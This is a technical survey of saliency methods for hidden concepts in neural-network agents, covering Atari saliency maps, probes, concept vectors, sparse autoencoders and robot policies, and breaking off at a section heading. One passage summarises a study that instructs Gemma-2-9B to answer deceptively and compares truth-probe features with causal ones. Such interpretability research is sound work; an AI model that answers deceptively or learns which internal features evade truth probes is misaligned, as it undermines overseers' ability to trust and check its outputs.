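# Saliency values for hidden concepts in neural networks: tracing why an agent chose an action

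## Why explain an action by concepts inside the network

A neural network that drives a car or plays a video game turns each observation into an action by computing many intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers vary with things a person can name, such as an obstacle on the road or a nearby enemy. To understand why the network chose one action over another, one can therefore ask how much each nameable quantity contributed to the choice. A saliency value is the share of the chosen output that a method attributes to one input or internal quantity. The older practice, which is still more common for agents, is to assign saliency values to the input, usually the pixels of an image. Work on hidden concepts instead assigns them to quantities inside the network.

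### A network cut in two

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. A toy driving agent, for example, might have a camera and two actions, brake and accelerate. Its policy, the function that maps the camera image to a probability for each action, is a neural network. The network first gives each action a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. If the logit is 2.8 for braking and 0.5 for accelerating, the probability of braking is about 91%. Most agents in this literature learned their policies through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over many trials to raise the total reward. Some game agents instead compute a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action, and pick the action with the largest Q-value. Q-values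 can be treated like logits here.

The hidden layers are the stages of computation between the image and the logits. For a given image, each hidden unit has a numerical value called its activation. A direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of units, also has an activation. A unit or direction counts as a concept if its activation tracks the presence of something a person can name.

Suppose we cut the network at one hidden layer. Let x be the image and a the list of activations at the cut. The first part of the network computes a = A(x), and the second part computes the logits F(a). If the cut crosses every route from input to output, the image can affect the action only through a. (A network with connections that skip the layer, or with a memory of earlier frames, needs a wider cut.) Here we explain how a influences F(a), but not why A produced those activations. If a shadow on the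 asphalt activates "obstacle ahead", we will still give an obstacle as the reason for braking, even if our account of F is flawless.

The usual starting point for measuring an activation's influence is the gradient, the rate at which a chosen logit changes when that activation changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A gradient of 2 means that adding 0.01 to the activation adds about 0.02 to the logit. The same rate may not hold for a large change, such as removing the concept altogether.

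### Active, credited, decisive

Suppose the toy agent's hidden layer holds three concepts on some frame: "daylight" with an activation of 3.0, "obstacle ahead" with 1.0 and "wet road" with 0.8. Let F compute the brake logit as twice the obstacle activation plus the wet-road activation, with a weight of zero on daylight, and keep the accelerate logit at 0.5. The brake logit is then 2.8, as above.

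Explanations of agents often conflate three questions: whether a concept is active, whether it is credited with the output, and whether changing it changes the action. Here, daylight is the most active concept but has no influence on the output. In a plain sum, the natural credit is weight times activation, which gives the obstacle 2.0 of the 2.8, the wet road 0.8 and daylight nothing. Ablating "obstacle ahead", which here means setting its activation to zero and rerunning F, lowers the brake logit to 0.8 and the probability of braking to 57%. An agent that takes the likelier action still brakes, because 0.8 exceeds the accelerate logit of 0.5. It accelerates only if "wet road" is ablated too, so the concept with the largest saliency value does not determine the action alone.

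In trained agents, too, how often a concept is used can be a poor guide to its importance. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the hidden activations of an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board into 64 clusters, then trained a policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. The most frequent cluster came up in 33.0% of positions. When Pravetz made the agent play random legal moves in those positions, its win rate against a standard Go program fell from 100% to 90.6%. Doing the same for a cluster that came up in only 15.4% of positions lowered the win rate to 51.8%. Pravetz also replaced the cluster number with a different one in 2,500 trials, and the move changed in 69.4% of them. A high rate is expected, since the policy receives only the cluster number. The remaining 30.6% of trials, in which the move stayed the same despite the wrong concept, are perhaps more interesting.

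### Saliency on the input image

Researchers first used saliency to explain image classifiers, then applied it to agents. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites 2016 work by Wang and colleagues that took the gradient of an agent's outputs with respect to a stack of input frames, giving one number per pixel that can be shown as a heatmap. Such maps take little compute and have a clear mathematical meaning, but they are hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the fact that changing the pixels along the gradient tends to produce images unlike any real frame.

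They instead blurred a small patch of the frame, reran the network, and recorded how far the logits moved. They repeated this every five pixels across the frame to produce the heatmap. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a grey square, whose edges could affect the output.

The maps suggested explanations that nobody had reached by watching the agents play. The Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. While the agent set up this shot, the heatmap highlighted its own paddle and hardly any of the area around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score rapidly from behind. The saliency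 for the network's estimate of future reward stayed on one end of the wall for 70 frames. They interpreted this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that encoded an expert player's preferred move, and control agents on frames where the same pixels were random. The heatmaps differed clearly between the two groups, although their play looked the same. Among 31 students, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the heatmaps. But Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this planted feature is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified the saliency. There was no known cause to check the Pong and Breakout explanations against.

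*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) computes saliency for objects instead of pixels. The method paints over one object with the background colour and subtracts the new Q-value from the old one, so a positive difference marks an object that raised the expected reward. For a Ms. Pacman screen, the map shows ghosts and pellets instead of a blur, which makes it easier to read, but it did not help people much in predicting the agent's moves. Of 40 participants, those who saw object maps guessed the next move correctly 58.0% of the time, and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference well within chance.

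### Testing the explanations by editing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had tested explanations based on saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they looked at, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about agents, and those 11 made 46 claims. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. Some could hardly be tested by experiment, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

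Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a falsifiable form of claim: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If that is right, the saliency should follow the objects when an experimenter rearranges the game. They also wanted to edit the game itself, because blurring or masking produces frames that the game could never draw, and the network's response to such frames may mean little. ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that exposes every internal variable, let them move a brick or an enemy and have the game draw the new screen. They trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and computed gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps on the altered states.

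Atrey and colleagues first examined the tunnel in Breakout. The gap in the bricks was highly salient on the original frame, in line with the popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When they slid the whole brick pattern sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's nearness to it could have explained this. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, but the original saliency pattern did not return. It also disappeared when they mirrored the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, which a general skill of aiming at tunnels does not explain.

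The second case came from Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage and avoid enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changed the reward that the agent collected over 1,000 steps, by differing amounts and typically because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in the unedited game. For object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. (The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix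 lists small p-values for three of the four. With so many time steps, even a slight correlation can be statistically significant, so its size matters more.) The saliency map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but gave little idea of which changes to the score would do harm.

The third case concerned enemies in the same game. Their object saliency was only weakly and inconsistently related to their distance from the agent, although they seemed to brighten on the maps as they came near, as expected if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.298 for one enemy to 0.119 for another. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, no correlation exceeded 0.063 in magnitude.

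The experiments by Atrey and colleagues count against the inference from bright pixels to a claim about tunnels or nearby enemies, but not against the maps themselves. A gradient map is by definition a correct record of the gradient, and a network whose response to a tunnel depends on the tunnel's place on the screen should produce just the maps they obtained. The experiments also cover only two games and one training algorithm. Those limits don't seem to me to affect their recommendation to use saliency maps for finding hypotheses and other experiments for testing them, since following it only requires running the test.

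### Input methods since then

Saliency maps remain popular. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works up to 2024 that explain single actions by the importance of input features, and 32 of them use saliency maps, mostly on Atari games. These maps work only for agents that observe images. Testing is still limited across the wider field, where only 55 of 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents compare their explanation method with another.

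The better recent work responds to this criticism. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over each object, average it over many frames, and repeat the main results with several saliency methods. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency, harmed neither group. These results matched what saliency predicted, but the researchers state that saliency profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, which is why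 they ran the behavioural test.

Their calculation happens to run through the last hidden layer. It scores the units there, keeps those that account for 90% of the total, and traces each one back to the image. The published profile then sums over the units, so it gives a score for the bricks but doesn't show how much any single unit contributed.

### What hidden concepts could add, and what they leave open

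Keeping the units separate would help with the difficulty Atrey and colleagues had. The same pixels can carry several meanings. A bright patch on a ghost does not distinguish "ghost nearby" from "ghost that is safe to eat", and a bright gap in the wall does not distinguish a tunnel from that corner of the screen. In principle, a hidden concept can stand for only one of these meanings. It can also keep its meaning when the object moves, so one value summarises "tunnel" wherever the tunnel is. And it can represent something with no location in an image, such as the judgement that a command is unsafe.

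*Escaping Local Views* (2026) gives an example from a combat game with several cooperating agents. One hidden concept, which the method assigned to a particular enemy unit, weakened as that enemy moved away, recovered when it came close again, and dropped sharply when it died. People can name this concept and follow it through a whole episode, but that does not show whether it drives the agent's choices. For three other concepts, the study held the value fully off or fully on. The win rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% when off, and to between 30% and 70% when on. The policy evidently depends on these concepts. But each setting covered only ten episodes, and since both extremes lowered the win rate, some of the drop may come from freezing a value that should vary.

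A hidden unit can be as tied to one corner of the screen as a pixel is, so independence from position needs to be checked in each case. A concept's name is also a guess about what the activation tracks. The named concepts may make up only part of a, with unlabelled activations carrying the rest of the influence on F.

An experimenter may also be able to read information from a hidden layer that the network does not use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact off the activations, were applied before the model began to reason. They recovered whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on states that were not in their training data, although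 the key is easy to recover because the prompt mentions it. Yet in three illustrative failures, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and still chose to walk into the wall.

After the model reasoned, the probes identified the agent's exact cell in 13.1% of cases, down from 34.8%, but the model's actions fitted the decoded beliefs better than before. When researchers edited readable activations during the reasoning, they gained only limited control over the action, but inserting a stretch of reasoning text from another decision redirected it. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one because it may have missed the direction that the network uses. Okcu and colleagues, who ran these tests, do not determine why individual edits failed.

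## Finding the concepts in a hidden layer

The toy driving agent came with its concepts already named. A hidden layer of a trained network is a list of dozens to thousands of unnamed numbers, so anyone who wants a saliency value for "obstacle ahead" must first find the unit or direction that deserves the name. Researchers have three main ways to do this. They can describe single neurons by formulas over the agent's state, fit directions to examples that a person has labelled, or train a second network that finds directions without labels. (They can also avoid the search by building the policy around a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass.)

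### Neurons described by formulas

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) study agents that observe a short list of numbers instead of an image. In LunarLander, for example, the agent lands a spacecraft using its position, velocity, angle, rotation and a contact sensor on each leg. The method takes a trained agent and a large sample of states from its play. It first turns each number into a few yes-or-no statements by cutting the number's range into intervals. Each cut divides the sampled states into two groups, and the method picks the cut that leaves the least variance within the groups in the agent's estimate of future reward. For vertical velocity the cuts fell at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, and Jiang and colleagues named the four intervals "fast descent", "slow descent", "stable hovering" and "ascent". These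 names are approximate, since a craft sinking at 0.4 units per second counts as "stable hovering".

Next, the method lists the states in which a neuron's activation is above zero and searches for a formula that is true in the same states. A formula joins up to five statements with "and", "or" and "not". Its score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a neuron is active in 40 states, a formula is true in 50 and the two overlap in 36, the score is 36/54, or 0.67. There are too many formulas to try all of them, so the search keeps the ten best at each step and extends only those. The highest-scoring formula it finds becomes the neuron's name.

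One LunarLander neuron matched "left leg down and right leg down" with a score of 0.984. Another scored 0.999 with a formula of five statements, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a detector of "high-energy" states, meaning great height or speed. That interpretation is doubtful, because the formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the horizontal velocity is within a moderate range that includes zero. A craft hovering motionless just above the pad meets those conditions. A neuron that is active nearly all the time can also score high easily, because any formula that is nearly always true will match it. The method doesn't filter out such neurons, since it drops only those active in fewer than 5% of states.

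These neurons are in the last hidden layer, so their saliency values are simple because each Q-value is a weighted sum of their activations, as in the toy agent. In Blackjack, a neuron that matches hands of 17 to 21 has a weight of 0.37 on "stick" and 0.16 on "hit", so each unit of activation raises the Q-value of sticking by 0.21 more than that of hitting. Jiang and colleagues also tested some of the names by changing the state until the formula was false. The main limitation is that single neurons matched any formula less well as the layers got wider, so they used only 64 units per layer, although wider agents also solved the task.

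Some work on single neurons uses "saliency" differently. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) defines a neuron's saliency for a concept as the normalised mutual information between its activation and the concept's label, which measures from 0 to 1 how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The neuron's selectivity for that concept is this saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts. The paper applies both measures to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency-department records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a specific code. Neither formula uses the network's output, so a neuron can score highly and still contribute nothing to the choice, like "daylight" in the toy agent.

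### Directions fitted to labelled examples

If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, no single neuron will match it, but a weighted combination of them might. A linear probe finds such a combination from examples. *Concept backpropagation* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) applies a typical method to a network that had learned 6×6 chess by playing itself. A person writes a rule that labels each position, for example by whether the queen is threatened. The network processes the positions, and the probe receives the activations a at the chosen layer. The probe computes σ(w·a + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the squared difference from the label plus a penalty on large weights. The resulting direction w is named after the concept the person chose to label.

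The same direction may also track other things. To see what a probe responds to, Hammersborg and Strümke search for a small change to the input that raises the probe's output. They tried this on a network that predicts house prices, with a probe for the number of bedrooms per occupant. In three of five examples, the change also added a substantial number of rooms overall, so the probe was responding to the size of the home as well as to bedrooms per occupant.

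Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned such directions into a measure of influence called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To study whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept vector v has length one and points at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side. The classifier's sensitivity to stripes on one image is then the directional derivative

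S = ∇F_k(a) · v,

where F_k is the logit for zebra and ∇F_k(a) is the list of its gradients with respect to the activations. S is the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For an agent, the states in which it chose to brake could take the place of the zebra images.

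The TCAV score is a poor measure of how strongly a concept affects the output. In the toy agent, the brake logit rises by 2 per unit of "obstacle ahead" and by 1 per unit of "wet road" on every frame. Both concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 1, even though "obstacle ahead" has twice the weight. "Wet road" would also get a positive S on a dry frame, where it adds nothing to the logit. *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes more generally that a large derivative does not measure the role the direction played in the decision. The derivative can also be close to zero when the concept mattered a lot, if the output has already levelled off.

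### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike probes and concept vectors, which find only the concepts someone thought to label. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features. If only a few features are active at a time, the autoencoder, which is a second network, can learn to separate them.

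In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, lightly adapted, the encoder turns the activations a into feature activations z, and the decoder rebuilds a from them:

z = σ(a W_enc + b_enc),  â = z W_dec + b_dec.

Here σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â over many activations recorded while the network runs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a study of robot policies, enforces sparsity by keeping only the 64 largest entries of z. It uses 8,192 features for a layer with 1,024 activations, so under 1% are active at once. It also adds a smaller term to the loss that trains inactive features to rebuild what the active ones missed, because otherwise many features would never be used.

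The features are numbered directions that have to be named afterwards. Usually a language model is given the passages on which a feature was most active and summarises what they share. Liu and Deng object that this describes when a feature is active, not what would change without it. For language models, they instead multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits, which shows the words the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B raises the logits of "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", among others. They then paired features whose words formed a coherent group with features of similar strength whose words did not. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the coherent feature changed the logit of its top word by more than ablating the other feature did. Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models met their criteria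 for a coherent group, and this share depends on the thresholds they chose.

Grant and colleagues name a robot feature by comparing its activation between tasks that involve a concept, such as opening something, and tasks that do not. They express the difference in standard deviations and multiply it by how often the feature is among the active 64. A name chosen this way can have little evidence behind it. Their feature for "interact" separates the relevant tasks with 100% accuracy, but only one of the ten tasks in that set counts as "interact", so the feature could equally well represent anything else peculiar to that task.

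### How the choice changes the saliency values

The same network on the same input can yield different saliency values depending on which concepts the researcher starts from, partly because the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose the toy agent's examples of wet roads often showed obstacles too, so the fitted vector for "wet road" is 0.6 times the obstacle direction plus 0.8 times the true wet-road direction. The sensitivity of the brake logit to this vector is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, twice the true value, and 1.2 of that comes from the obstacle direction. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular. To address this, they train the classifier on one concept against the other, which gives a direction for the difference between them.

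Sparse autoencoders have the opposite problem, because they can split one concept across several features. The obstacle contributes 2.0 to the toy agent's brake logit. If an autoencoder splits it into "car ahead" (0.7), "large shape in the centre" (0.7) and "something close" (0.6), then "wet road" (0.8) ranks first. Adding the three values restores the right order, but only if someone recognises that the features belong together. Some work on game agents groups units afterwards, by factorising their saliency values into a few patterns. Ablating a single feature can be misleading for the same reason. Across the five main robot policies that Grant and colleagues tested, ablating one feature had no effect on success in between 28% and 92% of the combinations of concept and task. They take this as a sign that several features carry each concept redundantly, though some of the features may have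 been irrelevant.

No autoencoder rebuilds the activations exactly. The true activations are a = â + e, where â is the reconstruction and e is the residual, and the rest of the network responds to e as well. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the saliency values of the features and the decoder's constant term add up to the output minus e's contribution. Even a small residual can have a large effect. In OpenVLA, a robot policy that picks each movement from 256 discrete steps, the autoencoders explained 87 to 96% of the variance in the activations. But when Grant and colleagues replaced a with â, the robot failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer, because small errors pushed the movement into the wrong step. For ablations they therefore subtract only the chosen feature's contribution and leave the residual in place. A list of saliency values should likewise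 include an entry for the residual.

### Readable but unused

All these methods can pick out information that the network does not use, as when a language model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that an accurate probe may be responding to something that only correlates with the concept. Activations can also matter where a probe does badly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, activation patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching there no longer changed the answer.

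Sometimes the network does use the concept but the probe has found the wrong direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this comes about in probes that predict a number. Along each principal direction of the activations, meaning directions chosen so that the activations vary independently along them, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, var is the variance of that activation, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Take one direction with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 5, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that is mere noise. Without a penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the noise. With λ/n = 1 they are about 0.45 and 0.001.

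Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with a probe for people's year of birth. They took the activation along the probe's direction from a prompt about one person, inserted it into a prompt about another, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the first person's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe predicted the birth year less accurately but lowered the squared error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically to change the output. Too strong a penalty makes the direction worse again, and Emneby and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the results of the interventions.

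Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe responds to with those the model responds to. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took an existing probe for truth. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Ablating features from both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed, against 6% for features only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Ablating features chosen by both their activation and their alignment with the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, against 6.1% for features chosen by alignment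 alone. This is expected if credit depends on both weight and activation.

### The robot policies

Grant and colleagues studied the same questions in agents that act in the physical world. The five main policies they studied are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. They ran more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all in simulation, and judged every claim about a hidden quantity by whether interfering with that quantity changed what the robot did.

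They trained linear probes to predict each component of the robot's movement from the activations. The probes reached an R² of 97 to 98%, so they accounted for nearly all the variance in the movement. The robot failed its tasks when the researchers removed the probes' directions from the activations as it worked, and they conclude that the policy relies on these directions. That is plausible, since the movement is computed from the activations, but they give no success rate for this test, and other kinds of damage also make these policies fail. When they replaced the activations in two late layers of one policy, π0.5, with random vectors of the same size, success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to zero on another. That intervention is far cruder than removing a few directions, but it shows that failure alone does not identify what a direction represents.

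Their comparison of features is more informative because both groups were treated the same way. In π0.5, ablating features chosen for how well they matched a concept left the success rate at 93%, while ablating features chosen for their correlation with the movement lowered it by 14 percentage points. Removing the concept-matched features may have done no harm partly because other features could have carried the same concept.

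These policies also often ignore the instruction, even though it can be read from their hidden layers. Probes on late layers could tell with over 99% accuracy whether the robot had received, for example, a correct, empty or negated instruction. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 episodes. It needed the instruction mainly when the scene allowed several goals. Without one, it succeeded in 31.6% of episodes where the objects made the goal fairly clear and in 5.8% where they did not. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction at layer 2 of the part that processes images and text. π0.5 then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 when they added a random direction. In an earlier trial, they had found no such effect at layers 9 and 13, although a classifier could identify the goal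 best at layer 13.

A direction with a proven effect can still have the wrong name. Researchers recorded activations from the robot policy π0.5 during one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. The effect was weaker in some other policies, at 52.1% in SmolVLA. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 trials the arm went to where the object had been. The activations behaved like a route to a place on the table, though an observer might have named them "pick up the block". An object and its usual place occur together during training, so a feature that tracks one also tracks the other, and only an experiment that separates them can show which name is correct.

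### Whether single features are necessary

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched six language models for features that respond to a single word and its variants, so the name of each feature is hardly in dispute. If such a feature matters, ablating it should make the model less likely to produce that word. They tested this layer by layer. In 178 of 208 layers, the word's logit fell significantly more than when they ablated a random feature of similar activation.

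The effects were often small, however. Features for numbers lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, but features for ordinary nouns, about half the total, lowered it by only 0.06. The logit moved by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the noun features.

The effect of ablation also depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature from a late layer lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from an early layer. Early features mainly affected later layers. In the Gemma models, removing them caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as removing late features did, though early features also have more layers after them to disrupt. A saliency value that counts only a feature's direct contribution to the logits will therefore suit late layers but undervalue features in early ones.

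The results also differed between families of autoencoders. When a feature from the LlamaScope family was ablated, the word returned to within twice its previous rank among the model's candidates in 96 to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features filled in for the missing one. For the GemmaScope family on Gemma-2 models, this happened in 62 to 71% of cases. The two families were trained on different language models, so the models themselves may explain some of the difference. But when Cho and colleagues matched features for the same words within the same Gemma models, features from one family still disrupted later layers more than those from another. Features for the same word in the same network can therefore differ in importance depending on which autoencoder they come from.

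## Computing a saliency value for a hidden concept

After naming a concept, we still have to work out how much of an action to credit to it. The result depends on which output we explain, what baseline we compare it with, and how we divide the difference among the concepts.

### Why this action and not that one

Saliency values divide up a single number, so from here on F(a) is one number computed from the hidden activations a, not the whole list of logits. In an agent, F(a) can be the value estimate (the network's forecast of future reward), the logit or Q-value of one action, or the difference between two actions' logits.

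A saliency value for the value estimate explains the agent's forecast, not its choice of action. An obstacle would normally lower a driving agent's forecast and raise its logit for braking, so the same concept can have a negative saliency value for one output and a positive one for the other. A single logit is closer to the action, but it includes influences that all actions share. Suppose an agent can either brake or continue, and "daylight" adds 3 to the logits for both actions. Daylight then has a saliency value of 3 for the braking logit, but it changes neither action's probability, because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the difference between the logits.

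*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which saliency methods mark a piece that had no part in the chosen move. The chess program Stockfish played a bishop move that trapped Black's rook and queen. White's own queen played no part in the trap, but removing it changed the Q-values of all moves by about the same amount, so the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues marked it as salient. Puri and colleagues instead convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which cancels any change common to all moves. They also lower a piece's score if removing it changes the relative probabilities of the other moves. Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with the resulting maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two older methods. The paper's text describes the maps with the 25% result as marginally better than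 none, but its own figures show that players did worse with them. The experiment measured how useful the maps were to people, not whether they matched Stockfish's calculation.

The second adjustment by Puri and colleagues is open to question. In the same position, removing a black pawn raises the expected reward of a different bishop move, so they count the pawn as irrelevant. But the pawn helps explain why Stockfish did not play that other move.

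Saliency for the difference between two actions' logits directly addresses why an agent chose one action over the other. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, points out that explaining the chosen action's output does not explain why the agent preferred it to the other candidates. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give an example in which the language model GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Saliency for a single logit usually falls on the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. The word "dog" raised the logit for "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raised it relative to "walking".

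Yin and Neubig then tested sentences in which a known earlier word determines the grammatically correct word, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, saliency for the difference in logits identified the earlier word better than saliency for a single logit, which did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the models relied on that earlier word. Yin and Neubig scored input words, but the same subtraction works for hidden units. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) subtracted an image classifier's score for "convertible" from its score for "sports car" and measured how hidden units influenced the difference. In most of the few images they show, the most influential unit responded to the car's hard top.

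With more than two actions, the choice needs a separate explanation against each alternative, since a reason to brake rather than continue may not be a reason to brake rather than swerve. Explaining the logit difference instead of the probability also helps, because a probability near 1 hardly changes. If the logit difference is 10, removing a concept that contributes 3 to it lowers the probability of braking only from 99.995% to 99.91%.

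### The gradient and its product with the activation

Consider a new version of the toy driving agent, which chooses between braking and continuing. The logit for braking minus the logit for continuing is

F = max(0, 2a1 + a2 − 1),

where a1 is "obstacle ahead", a2 is "wet road" and a third concept, a3, is "pedestrian sign". On the frame in question, all three activations are 1. F is then 2, and the probability of braking is about 88%. The −1 acts as a threshold, because the evidence counts only once 2a1 + a2 exceeds 1. With a baseline of zero for every concept, F is 0, so there are 2 units to divide.

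The gradient on this frame is 2 for the obstacle, 1 for the wet road and 0 for the sign. As a measure of importance, it has the defect that it depends on the scale of the activations. If the network stored "obstacle ahead" at half the size and gave it twice the weight, the gradient would double although every decision stayed the same. Multiplying by the activation removes this dependence:

saliency of concept i = a_i × ∂F/∂a_i.

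The products are 2, 1 and 0. The pedestrian sign is as active as the other concepts but has zero saliency, because F does not depend on a3. The sign could still have nonzero saliency for another output, such as the value estimate.

The three products add up to 3, although F is only 2, because they are calculated as if the slope measured on this frame continued all the way down to zero. Following that slope down from 2 would end at −1, but the real F stops at 0 because it is flat below the threshold. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove that, for a baseline of zero, the products add up correctly if scaling all the activations by any factor scales the output by the same factor. Leaving out the added constants gives many common network designs this property. Without the −1, the toy agent's F would be 3 and the products would account for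 all of it. Hesse and colleagues report that leaving out these constants reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two applications.

Close to a threshold, the error can be much larger than the output. If the obstacle activation is 0.5 and the wet-road activation is 0.02, F is 0.02, yet the product credits the obstacle with 1.0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) calls this overshoot. Its example places the unit just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, so it shows overshoot only if the unit is moved just above the threshold.

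The product can also be too small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

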